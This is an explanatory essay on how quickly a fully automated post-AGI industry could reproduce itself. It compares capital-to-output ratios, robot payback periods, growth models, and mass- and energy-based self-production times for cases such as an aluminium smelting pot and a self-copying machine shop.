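# How fast could factories copy themselves? Evidence from the self-production time of existing industry

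## What self-production time measures and how it relates to doubling time

Industry makes most of what new factories consist of, including girders, lathes, robot arms and halls. One way to estimate how soon a fully automated industrial base could build a second one of the same size is to compare what existing factories produce in a year with the equipment they use to produce it. This comparison gives a *self-production time*, which is how long a stock of equipment takes to make products equal to itself in value, mass or number. A *doubling time* is how long a growing stock takes to become twice as large when its own output is added to it. For a plant with a self-production time of one year, the two can differ by almost four months.

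The question took its present form in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, the independent researcher Carl Shulman asked how long computers, robots and factories would take to produce an equivalent quantity of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) gave a first estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought. The most detailed work is *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, who condensed it for general readers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). These estimates are only partly independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their main method, and Binder thanks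 Davidson for comments.

People ask how fast factories could copy themselves mainly because the speed could affect who holds power. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Shulman's other reason, from the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, is that the speed determines how long governments have to react.

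### Stocks, flows and what counts as output

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount per year. The capital stock is the machines, buildings and infrastructure in use; output is a flow. Dividing the first by the second leaves a time. In the example that Davidson and Hadshar use, a factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of value a year has a ratio of one year, and a factory of the same worth that produces half as much has a ratio of two. (Their summary table prints the fraction upside down, but the worked numbers are right.)

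What to count as output is less obvious. Suppose a plant holds $100 million of equipment and sells $200 million of machinery a year, after buying $120 million of castings, motors and electricity. Its sales equal the value of its equipment in six months. But its suppliers made more than half of that value, using equipment that this calculation omits. The plant's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from suppliers, is $80 million a year, giving a self-production time of fifteen months. Value added is the better match for the plant's own capital, and most estimates in money use it.

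Value added consists of wages, profits and taxes on production. Today, wages go mostly to feeding, housing and entertaining the workforce. In an economy without workers, that money could also buy equipment, minus the cost of the robots.

Then there is the question of how hard the equipment works. Utilisation is actual output as a share of what the installed machines could produce, and a plant that runs one shift, five days a week, is open for about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Binder, in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, draws on a US Census Bureau survey of plant capacity to set out four levels:

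- current operation;
- full production within the existing shifts;
- emergency running around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance;
- a theoretical limit in which no machine ever stops.

He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two. Running machines for longer hours increases what each one produces but doesn't reduce the materials needed per unit of output.

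Finally, a share of the capital stock wears out or is retired each year. This depreciation runs at about 10 to 20 per cent for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for structures in the US accounts that Binder uses. The accounts estimate it from the ages at which firms retire their assets, so they assign a lathe the same rate whether it runs for one shift or three. That is about right for a pipeline, which corrodes whether or not it is used, but it understates the wear on machines with moving parts when they run for more shifts. Some measured depreciation is instead obsolescence, where firms scrap sound machines because better ones exist. A calculation that holds technology fixed should exclude obsolescence, which would lower the rate.

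### The growth rule for a single sector

Take one sector that makes its own equipment. Call its capital stock *K*. Each year it produces new capital worth *aK*, where *a* is output per unit of capital, and loses *dK* to wear, where *d* is the depreciation rate. If all the output goes back in, the stock grows at the rate

*g = a − d*

Because additions are always proportional to the stock, the stock grows exponentially and reaches *K* × e^(*gt*) after *t* years. It has doubled when *gt* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / *g*, or 0.693 / (*a − d*). The self-production time is 1/*a*.

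A plant that makes its own value in one year has *a* = 1. Ignoring wear, if each new machine starts work as soon as it is made, the plant doubles in 0.693 of a year, or 8.3 months, because machines made in January are already making machines in February. If the new machines all sit in a warehouse until 31 December and start together, the plant doubles in 12 months. Shorter waits give doubling times between 8.3 and 12 months.

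| When new machines start work | Stock after one year (start = 1) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.72 | 8.3 months |
| At the end of each month | 2.61 | 8.7 months |
| At the end of each quarter | 2.44 | 9.3 months |
| Every six months | 2.25 | 10.3 months |
| At the end of the year | 2.00 | 12 months |

Real delays can be much longer than the wait in this example. A factory building may take a year or two to go up, and delays like that can push the doubling time well past the self-production time.

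Wear also lengthens the doubling time, and its effect is larger for equipment that takes longer to reproduce itself. The next table assumes that new machines start working immediately.

| Self-production time | Doubling time, no wear | Doubling time, 10% wear a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
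| 10 years | 6.9 years | never |

In the bottom row, the plant uses all its output to replace what breaks. At 10 per cent wear, the doubling time is longer than the self-production time once the self-production time exceeds about three years. Davidson and Hadshar treat the ratio of capital to value added as the doubling time, which is equivalent to the year-end case with no wear. For ratios of one or two years, this overstates the doubling time by a few months, well within the uncertainty of their order-of-magnitude estimate.

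Higher utilisation shortens the doubling time by raising *a*. Suppose a plant with *a* = 0.5 and 5 per cent annual wear doubles its running hours, and so its output. If wear depends only on elapsed time, the doubling time falls from 18.5 months to 8.8, slightly less than half. If wear rises in proportion to running hours, it falls to 9.2 months.

All of this assumes that every unit of output goes back into the sector. If only a share *s* does, growth is *sa − d*. Binder estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. With *s* = 0.2 and the illustrative values *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.07, growth is 3 per cent a year, which doubles the economy every 23 years. That is close to the record since 1900, for which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put world growth at about 3 per cent a year and the doubling time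 at 20 to 30 years. With *s* = 1 and the same *a* and *d*, the economy would double in 1.6 years.

Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He seems to mean half of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, because his model doubles in about ten months when everything is reinvested, and halving net investment exactly doubles that time. Reinvesting half of gross output would slow growth more. He also argues that competition would keep the reinvested share high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years.

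The rule assumes that the sector makes everything it needs, which is a large simplification. A car factory has to sell its cars to get presses and welding lines, but an industrial base that is copying itself as a whole has nobody outside to sell to. Its growth therefore depends on all the industries in the chain expanding together, and modeling this requires many sectors.

### Why a robot that pays for itself in weeks does not double in weeks

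The much shorter times that also appear in this debate measure financial payback, which is how long a machine takes to save its own price in wages. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing workers paid $30 an hour, earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Shulman made a similar calculation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that this was the financial return, Shulman agreed that the physical return would diverge from it.

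The gap comes mostly from the cost of the factory. A robot's price today includes only a small fraction of that cost, because the maker spreads it over perhaps ten years of production. An industry trying to double within a year has to build a whole new plant for that year's output. The plant will keep working afterwards, but most of the return has to come early, so Shulman multiplies the capital cost by about ten. Davidson and Hadshar make the same correction, dividing the period over which firms now write off a factory by the target doubling time. Shulman still arrives at a doubling time of months, but only by assuming large cost reductions from scale, removing labour and better technology.

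### Labour as the brake, and the assumption that removes it

No economy has ever doubled in a year or two, even if the arithmetic allows it, and all these sources explain this by a shortage of labour. Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that as factories multiply and workers do not, each factory and each tool has fewer people to run it, so the next one is worth less. In the rule, *a* falls as *K* grows, until *sa* only just covers *d* and growth stops. The human population grows by about 1 per cent a year, and investing in more machines will not speed that up. So it makes sense for people today to consume most of what they produce.

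The estimates therefore assume full automation, with robots doing the physical work and AI doing the cognitive work. Factories can then make their own workers, so *a* stays constant and growth can compound without any inventions beyond the automation itself. The robots and the data centres that run them add to the capital stock. Binder writes in the article that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not change the growth rate significantly, but this is hard to reconcile with Part 1 of his series, where the same rise cuts the rate by about two-fifths.

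Binder argues that the assumption is plausible because hardware has never been the obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can already do skilled work, and an AI able to do every remote job could supply that control. He also says that current systems are not close to AGI.

The strongest doubt concerns partial automation. In a model of automation and growth by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so the tasks that nobody has automated keep total production finite even if the output of other tasks is infinite. Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but argues that this matters less than it seems. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers.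 At one doubling a year, that is a little over four years of growth. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work, but some of it requires considerable training, as an accountant would need to splice high-voltage cable.

The calculations provide no evidence about whether full automation will arrive. Vasco Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is (Grilo 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Effective Altruism Forum). Binder partly agrees. He accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but says they are then making a prediction about technology rather than economics.

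### An achievable rate and the fastest possible rate

If existing plants produce their own value in a given time, then that pace of production is achievable. We can't infer from this the fastest pace that physics or better engineering would allow, because the plants weren't designed to copy themselves quickly. Engineers designed them around human workers at human wages, for owners content to recover their money over a decade.

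This is why Binder can call the same number both a maximum and a conservative lower bound. It is a maximum for today's methods, assuming all output is reinvested and the mix of industries is already ideal for growth. If methods improve, it is a lower bound on how fast an automated economy could eventually grow. Replying to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he distinguished this number from how fast the economy would grow starting with today's equipment. That growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine shops.

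Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, which lowers its central estimate for the doubling time from about a year to between four and eight months. The lower estimate is modelled, and the paper describes it as a grab bag of effects with separate uncertainties.

Living things show that physics allows even faster doubling. Cyanobacteria, which run on sunlight, can double in 12 hours to a day in ideal conditions, and duckweed in a couple of days. Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains as a guide, and cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks. These examples are weak evidence about whether machines that also have to make steel and microchips could double as quickly. Shulman raises the biological comparison in both interviews, but bases his own estimate of months on robots of a familiar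 kind.

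## What the ratio of capital to output implies

The national accounts give a rough value for *a*, the output per unit of capital in the growth rule. Davidson and Hadshar found that US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. On those figures, *a* is 0.48 and the self-production time is 2.1 years.

The note gives US manufacturing's capital as $5.4 billion and its value added as $2.6 billion, but both amounts must be in trillions. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, private assets other than housing were worth $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022. Manufacturing would hold 16 per cent of that if its capital were worth $5.4 trillion, but only one six-thousandth if it were worth $5.4 billion. Value added of $2.6 trillion is about a tenth of that year's GDP of roughly $26 trillion, which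 is the usual share for US manufacturing. These comparisons confirm the unit but not the exact amounts.

Davidson and Hadshar take the ratio of capital to output as a doubling time of about two years. If output were reinvested continuously, the doubling time would be 1.4 years, or 1.7 years if 7 per cent of the capital wore out each year.

### From two years to one

They then adjust the two years for four things. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster costs more, but they count this as minor because some very large plants have gone up faster, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days.

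The next adjustment is for the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of making capital goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder allows 10 cents of robot body and 5 cents of data centre for each dollar of annual wages they replace. If wages are half of manufacturing's value added, or $1.3 trillion, the replacements would cost about $0.2 trillion at these rates, and the self-production time would rise from 2.1 years to a little under 2.2. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, it would rise to 2.8.

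However, Davidson and Hadshar note that an automated factory can run day and night, which they expect to outweigh the cost of the robots. That seems right on average, but some of the industries with the most capital would gain little. Binder estimates that utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 of the week's 168 hours, compared with 40 in construction. Oil refineries and chip factories also rarely stop.

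Better management makes the largest difference to the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar think that putting AI in charge of the machines could cut it by a factor of two to four, which alone would shorten two years to between six months and one year. They base this on how much workers and firms differ in productivity today. The best manual workers produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average in their firm, and a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. A gain of two from workers multiplied by a gain of three from firms gives six, which they reduce to two to four because new factories are hard to build quickly.

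This step is the weakest because the growth rule uses output per unit of capital, and differences between workers are a loose guide to that. A machinist who works twice as fast produces no more if the furnace or the press sets the pace. Firms also differ in equipment quality, which AI couldn't improve quickly without good robots, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Without the management gain, their method gives about two years, or somewhat less if factories run at night.

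The note gives two different estimates of the initial doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", and the appendix puts this method's result at roughly one year or less but then gives a few years as likely. The longer figure may come from the precedents listed just before it, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years. A later calculation in the same appendix starts from one year again. The estimate is best read as between one year and a few years.

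### A robot that earns back its price

The other estimate in the note starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot does six times as much, because it works three times the hours and AI directs it as well as a highly productive person directs their own body. It therefore earns $240,000 a year. They take a price of $100,000, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so the robot pays for itself in five months. (The summary table inverts this fraction as well.)

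Binder calculates his six-week payback from almost the same earnings, about $260,000 a year. Nearly all the difference comes from his price of $30,000, which is a guess at the price under mass production. He notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. But in Part 1 he puts the present cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

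Existing industrial robots pay back more slowly. Thunder Said Energy, an energy research consultancy, tabulated more than 20 cases in which a robot cost an average of $130,000 to deploy and paid back in an average of 1.5 years. About $100,000 of spending replaced one full-time job. These robots do narrow tasks such as welding and stacking pallets, so the cases don't test how quickly a machine that can do any job would pay back.

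These payback periods are not doubling times, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the plant that made it. With plant now written off over ten years, Davidson and Hadshar's correction multiplies that part of the price by ten for a doubling time of one year and by five for a doubling time of two years.

The result depends on what share of the price goes to plant, including the suppliers' plant. They don't give that share, so the table below applies their rule to several possible values and shows how long a robot takes to earn the cost of a new robot plus its share of new plant.

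| Share of the robot's price that pays for plant | $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year | $30,000 robot earning $260,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 30% | 15 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 9 months |

Even a small share for plant makes a large difference. Davidson and Hadshar check the rule at two years and say a robot would by then have earned six times its five-month earnings. The multiple is about five, but their conclusion that two years is affordable still holds because plant is only part of the price.

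They also argue that building faster costs more. A factory now takes one or two years to build, and doubling every five months would mean finishing one in weeks. They expect the added cost of that speed to be very large, and to fade at around two years. Together, the cost of new plant and the added cost of speed raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years. If half the cost of making a robot is human cognitive work, which AI would do almost for free, the estimate halves to about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the ratio for manufacturing.

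Another reason for caution is that the calculation values a robot's work at a human wage. An employer pays $30 for an hour of someone's work because that person has a truck to drive or a lathe to run. If robots multiplied but trucks and lathes did not, an hour of robot work would soon be worth much less than $30.

At first, the cost of new plant wouldn't matter much, because robot makers could take over existing factories. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* looks at converting car plants, and warns that growth could slow considerably once the existing industrial base is fully used and companies have to build new factories. Estimates of the long-run doubling time therefore have to include the cost of new plant.

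### What a dollar of capital includes

Both estimates depend on money values, and what they count as capital can change the answer severalfold. The table below compares four definitions of US capital at the end of 2022 with that year's GDP. The figures for equipment and for private assets without housing come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' fixed-asset accounts, and the two larger totals come from its *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*.

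| What counts as capital | Value | Years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Private equipment, without housing | $8.6 trillion | 0.3 |
| All private assets except housing | $33.7 trillion | 1.3 |
| All private assets, including housing | $66.3 trillion | 2.6 |
| All private and public assets | $86.4 trillion | 3.3 |

An economy that copied only its machines could apparently do so in four months, while one that also copied its houses, roads and schools would need more than three years. A robot economy needs few houses, but it does need roads, water and power, much of which never appears in a factory's accounts. When Binder adds the public infrastructure that private industry depends on, such as highways and publicly owned electric utilities, his total for capital rises from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. If manufacturing needs public assets in the same proportion, its self-production time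 rises from 2.1 years to 2.6.

Value added leaves out the materials and electricity that factories buy, but a growing industrial base also has to expand the mines and power stations that supply them. Suppose that a fifth of the value of a new machine comes from mining, power and transport, that those industries hold capital worth five years of their value added, and that the rest comes from industries with manufacturing's ratio of 2.1 years. The average is then 2.7 years. The one-fifth and the five years are illustrative, and a proper calculation needs input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

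Measuring output by sales instead of value added would lower the ratio to ten months if manufacturers' sales were 2.5 times their value added. But sales would count the same steel three times: when the mill sells it, when it is sold as part of a gearbox, and when it is sold as part of a lathe.

Intangible assets may make the published ratio too high. The Bureau's fixed assets include software and the results of research as well as buildings and machines. A company can copy a design for almost nothing, so a second factory needs no second research programme. Davidson and Hadshar describe their $5.4 trillion as physical capital but don't say whether it includes research. If a third of it were intangible, the self-production time would be 1.4 years instead of 2.1. Binder counts only equipment and structures. The Bureau's figures exclude land, which can't be manufactured, so the ratio doesn't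 show whether sites will be available.

Some value added also has little to do with the capacity to build machines or factories. Part of a drug company's earnings is a return on its patents, and a food factory cannot make machine tools, however much its products sell for. An average for all of manufacturing includes both kinds of value added.

Wages are a subtler problem, because they are part of the price of the machines. Making labour free would leave the ratio unchanged if wages made up the same share of the cost of capital and output, but the shares differ. For example, a plant with $2 million of equipment and $1 million of annual value added has a ratio of two years. If wages, traced back through every supplier, account for 70 per cent of the cost of the equipment and 40 per cent of the value of the output, then without wages the equipment costs $0.6 million, the output is worth $0.6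 million a year, and the ratio falls to one year. If the two percentages are swapped, the ratio rises to four years. In practice, prices would not simply drop by the wage component, because the return on capital would also change. This is one reason why Binder avoids converting his results into GDP and calls the concept potentially misleading for an economy of this kind.

Ordinary price changes can also move the ratio. The Bureau values assets at their current replacement cost, and during 2022 private assets other than housing rose in value by 12 per cent, mostly because construction and equipment became more expensive. Output prices rose too, which offset some of the effect on the ratio, but if building costs rose faster than other prices, the measured ratio would increase without any change in the factories.

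Today's ratio also reflects low interest rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that these favour equipment that lasts for decades. Owners who wanted to double their capital stock every year would choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

### Raw materials

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories would still need ore and energy to make new factories. When demand for these surged, prices would jump, and land and capital would replace labour as the scarce inputs. Mines are also slow to open. The reader cited averages of more than ten years from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production.

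Davidson replied that the ratio already allows for resource costs, because mining ore creates value added just as making machines does. He suggested imagining that the world's entire capital stock did nothing but mine and build factories, and asking how long it would take to double. He also argued that capital could double in less than three years even if mines took three years to build. Robots could double every year if each three-year round of construction multiplied the number of mines by eight. Past shortages had led people to find new sources and substitutes, and he saw no reason why rising prices should outweigh those responses this time.

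The point about delays is correct, but the expansion has to begin while the economy is still small. To have eight times as many mines in three years, the economy must immediately start building seven new mines for each existing one. That is feasible only if mining is a small industry, and Binder puts it at about 1 per cent of output. Davidson's other point fits a ratio for the whole economy better than the one in the note, which covers only manufacturing, so its $5.4 trillion excludes mining equipment and its $2.6 trillion excludes ore.

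Economists usually deal with natural resources by adding a fixed input to the model. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a working paper that reviews the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) call this input land and assume that it always earns the same share of income. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, and their share is not noticeably rising. If that share stayed at 5 per cent, output per machine would fall by 3.4 per cent each time the number of machines doubled. After ten doublings, with about a thousand times as many machines, each one would still produce 71 per cent of what it did at the start. Without new technology, growth eventually stops in this model, but resources barely slow the first few doublings.

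The share stays constant only if other inputs can replace scarce resources easily enough. If some resource has no good substitute, its share climbs towards 100 per cent as machines multiply, and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek think that a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. They point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. This argument applies to energy, and it applies to ores only as long as there is enough energy to extract them from poorer deposits. It doesn't account for the time it takes to open the mines.

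### Growth models for whole economies

Davidson and Hadshar's ratio is a special case of a model that economists have used for decades. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, machines can do everything that workers do, and *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital then grows at *sA − d*, which is the single-sector rule applied to the whole economy. They also show that growth can be fast even if people remain essential for producing consumer goods, as long as machines can make more machines.

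In a variant of the model, owners can invest in robots or other equipment. They begin building robots once equipment is plentiful enough relative to workers, and from then on they split their investment so that both earn the same return. Cheaper robots raise that return less than proportionally. If equipment's share of income is one-third, a tenfold fall in the price of robots multiplies the return by 4.6. At a given wage, the same fall would cut a robot's payback time to a tenth, so the change in payback time overstates how much faster the economy could grow.

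For an actual growth rate, the model needs numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, supply some for the United States: $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers, and a 70 per cent share of income for labour. They ask when growth would exceed 30 per cent a year, the threshold that they call explosive, if AI workers could replace people and technology stood still. The answer is a condition on *c*, the cost of the computing needed to match one worker, and *s*, the share of output that the economy invests:

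*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, investing 20 per cent of output is enough, close to the share Western countries have historically invested. They also find that delays of a few years in building up the stock of AI workers reduce the growth rate only a little.

The same formula can be applied to an economy that reinvests all its output, which is the case the factory ratios describe. Growth in the model is proportional to *s* and falls as *c* rises. With all output reinvested and *c* at $15,000, the economy grows at a rate of 1.5 a year and doubles in under six months. That is much faster than the two years for manufacturing, mainly because an AI worker in the model consists only of computing hardware and electricity, while physical work also needs a robot. If body and computing together cost $50,000 for each worker replaced, the doubling time would be about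 13 months. The model's capital figure errs in the opposite direction, making growth look too slow, because it is close to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis total of $66.3 trillion for private assets, about half of which is housing.

Erdil and Besiroglu also summarise a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines at first do only the jobs that suit them best and later do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3 to about 40 per cent a year, a doubling roughly every two years. Binder lists Hanson's model, along with Trammell and Korinek and Davidson and Hadshar, among the estimates that agree with his own doubling time of about a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hanson's 40 per cent is roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, so it reflects technical progress and not how fast existing factories can copy themselves. Trammell and Korinek's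 model of automated production also gives no value for *A*.

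## How long machines take to process their own mass

Measuring self-production time in mass rather than money avoids the effects of prices, wages and interest rates. Dividing a machine's mass by the mass of finished parts it produces per hour gives the number of hours it needs to process its own mass.

Suppose a machining centre, a computer-controlled machine that mills and drills metal, weighs 5 tonnes and finishes 5 kilograms of parts an hour. It needs 1,000 hours to finish its own mass in parts, which is about six weeks of continuous running or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. Its output is 1 kilogram an hour per tonne of equipment, a measure that makes it easy to compare a small machine with a large factory.

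These numbers are illustrative. Manufacturers publish the weight and motor power of their machines but rarely a rate in kilograms per hour, because the rate depends on the part. A machining centre might rough out a plain steel block in minutes and spend days on a mould of the same weight. Machines that shape a whole part in one stroke can be much faster. A line of presses weighing 500 tonnes that stamped a 5-kilogram panel every six seconds would process 3 tonnes an hour, or its own weight in a week of continuous running.

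A finished kilogram usually passes through several machines, and capacity has to grow at every step. The time for the whole chain is the sum of the times for each step. A step's time is the mass of its equipment divided by its hourly rate, multiplied by the kilograms that go through it for each finished kilogram. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Step | Equipment | Rate per hour | Kilograms through the step per finished kilogram | Hours |
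|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting and casting | 10 t | 100 kg | 1.5 | 150 |
| Machining | 5 t | 5 kg | 1 | 1,000 |
| Grinding | 2 t | 0.5 kg | 0.1 | 400 |
| Assembly | 0.5 t | 1 kg | 1 | 500 |
| Whole chain | | | | 2,050 |

The chain takes twelve weeks to process its own mass, twice as long as the machining centre alone. Melting adds the least time, even though it handles the most metal. Only a tenth of the metal needs grinding, but that step takes a fifth of the total time.

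### An aluminium pot

In the last part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works through a real industrial process, aluminium smelting. Smelting takes place in pots, steel tanks in which a strong electric current separates the metal from its oxide. Binder's example pot stands on a concrete pad, holds a bath of molten salt and carbon electrodes, and has its own equipment for converting the power supply to direct current.

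| Part of the pot | Mass | Share of mass | Share of the energy needed to make the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete foundation | 86.4 t | 43% | 3% |
| Carbon blocks | 44.9 t | 22% | 60% |
| Steel shell, hoods and collector bars | 27.0 t | 13% | 14% |
| Firebrick lining | 24.7 t | 12% | 3% |
| Molten salt | 14.0 t | 7% | 8% |
| Aluminium conductors | 4.3 t | 2% | 12% |
| Other electrical parts | 0.5 t | under 1% | 1% |

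The total is about 202 tonnes. The pot produces about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, or 2.2 tonnes a day, so it processes its own mass in about 91 days. Leaving out the concrete, which is heavy but takes little energy to make, cuts this to 52 days.

No smelter operates this pot. Binder had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 size the lightest plant that could do the job at today's efficiency and last one year. To compare the design with the US aluminium industry, he divides the energy used to make the plant by the energy that flows through it each day, which gives 16 days for the design and 38 for the industry. If real pots were heavier than the design in the same proportion, they would take about seven months to process their own mass. Seven months is probably an overestimate, because the industry figure also covers the refineries that supply the oxide.

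In two days, the pot makes as much aluminium as its own conductors contain. The rest of a second pot would have to come from steel mills, brickworks and cement kilns, so the 91-day figure shows how heavy the plant is for its output but is a poor guide to how soon it could be copied.

### Energy per kilogram

There is also a version of the calculation that uses energy. If it takes *e* joules to make a kilogram of equipment, and the equipment puts *p* watts per kilogram of its own mass to work, then

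*self-production time = e / p*

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing 50 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram by 100 watts per kilogram gives 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days.

The result depends heavily on the power figure. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that equipment across industry takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and uses between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. The reader concluded that industry could double in several months to a year, but the formula gives about four months at 10 watts and more than three years at 1 watt. Industry would need to average more than 3 watts per kilogram to double within a year.

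For the aluminium pot, the result also depends on whether the formula uses the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium or a kilogram of pot. The pot uses about 2 megawatts, including the energy its suppliers use, or 9.7 watts per kilogram of pot. A kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ to make, which again gives 91 days. A kilogram of pot, nearly half of which is concrete, takes only about 13 MJ, which gives the 16 days in Binder's comparison. The 16-day figure is the relevant one for copying the pot, as long as other plants can turn energy into bricks and steel as easily as the pot turns it into aluminium.

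The formula works well for furnaces and smelters, where the energy supply limits the processing rate, but badly for machining and assembly, where much of the time goes on positioning, measuring and changing tools.

### How long a machine shop takes to copy itself

A general machine shop can make most of the parts of another machine shop, so people have tried to estimate how long that would take. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a machine called an Autofac, which nobody has built. It would be a metal box one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms, and would contain a two-armed robot, a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a heat-treating oven and smaller tools for jobs such as winding motors and rolling sheet metal. Software in a remote data centre would run it.

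Feynman starts with a shop of normal size. He takes the weight and price of every machine in it, subtracts the cost of the steel, and assumes that the rest of the price paid for labour. This comes to about a year of one machinist's work. A professional machinist agreed with the figure, which Feynman calls weak evidence. He then makes three adjustments:

- the machines are one-fifth of normal size, which he expects to make them five times faster;
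- the robot never sleeps, which makes it four times faster than a person working shifts;
- the robot is clumsy, which doubles the time.

One-fifth times one-quarter times two is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. At full size, the robot shop would take about 25 weeks and weigh 125 times as much as the Autofac, or 6.25 tonnes. A machinist who builds 6.25 tonnes of machinery in a 2,000-hour working year completes about 3 kilograms an hour, roughly in line with the machining centre above.

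A commenter on another LessWrong post, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years. That figure excludes electronics, high-speed steel tools, diamond powder and perhaps bearings, which the commenter doubted a shop could make. Feynman's shop makes its own bearings and steel cutting tools, so the commenter's shop takes five times as long to do less of the work.

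One possible reason is that Feynman infers the labour from the price of machine tools, and the factories that make them have specialised equipment and produce in batches. The commenter expected much of the time to go on repetitive work such as making screws, which a specialist supplier can do far faster than a machinist with a lathe. Feynman argues that his figure is too high, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. But he says it would be too low if he had forgotten some highly productive machine, so he included equipment for screws, wire and bearings.

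Feynman and the commenter may also have different shops in mind. Feynman's weighs 6.25 tonnes at normal size, little more than the single machining centre in the illustration. At his rate of 6.25 tonnes a year, five years of work would produce about 31 tonnes of machinery, and a well-equipped shop could easily weigh that much. The commenter gave no size, so a difference in size could explain the whole gap.

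How much the smaller size helps is also disputed. The factor of five applies to the machines' movements, but it applies to clamping, measuring and assembly only if the robot also handles small parts five times faster. The table below shows Feynman's other adjustments applied to both starting points, including a case in which only half of the work speeds up.

| Labour to build a shop | Robot shop, normal size | One-fifth size, all work five times faster | One-fifth size, half of the work five times faster |
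|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 6 months | 1.5 years |

The results range from five weeks to two and a half years, and nobody has built a shop this way to narrow them down. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, say that a modern machine shop or industrial park may take from months to a year, but they give no calculation.

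An isolated machine shop may also be a slow way to copy machinery. Another point in the LessWrong discussion was that real machine shops spend little of their time making tools for other shops. They buy from a world economy whose specialised suppliers let it reproduce itself from raw materials much faster than an isolated shop could.

Freitas and Merkle use their estimate to explain why nobody has built a self-copying factory. Expanding a factory a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years. Throughout, the owner would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely, and the factory would be nearly obsolete by the end. Full automation would eliminate those wages but would not keep the factory from becoming obsolete.

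### Why smaller machines are faster

If a machine shrinks in all its dimensions and its tools keep moving at the same speed, each operation takes less time because the tools travel a shorter distance. The masses of the machine and the part it works on are both proportional to *L*³, where *L* is the machine's length. The time for each operation is proportional to *L*, so the mass the machine processes per hour is proportional to *L*². Its self-production time, which is its own mass divided by the mass it processes per hour, is therefore proportional to *L*, or to the cube root of its mass.

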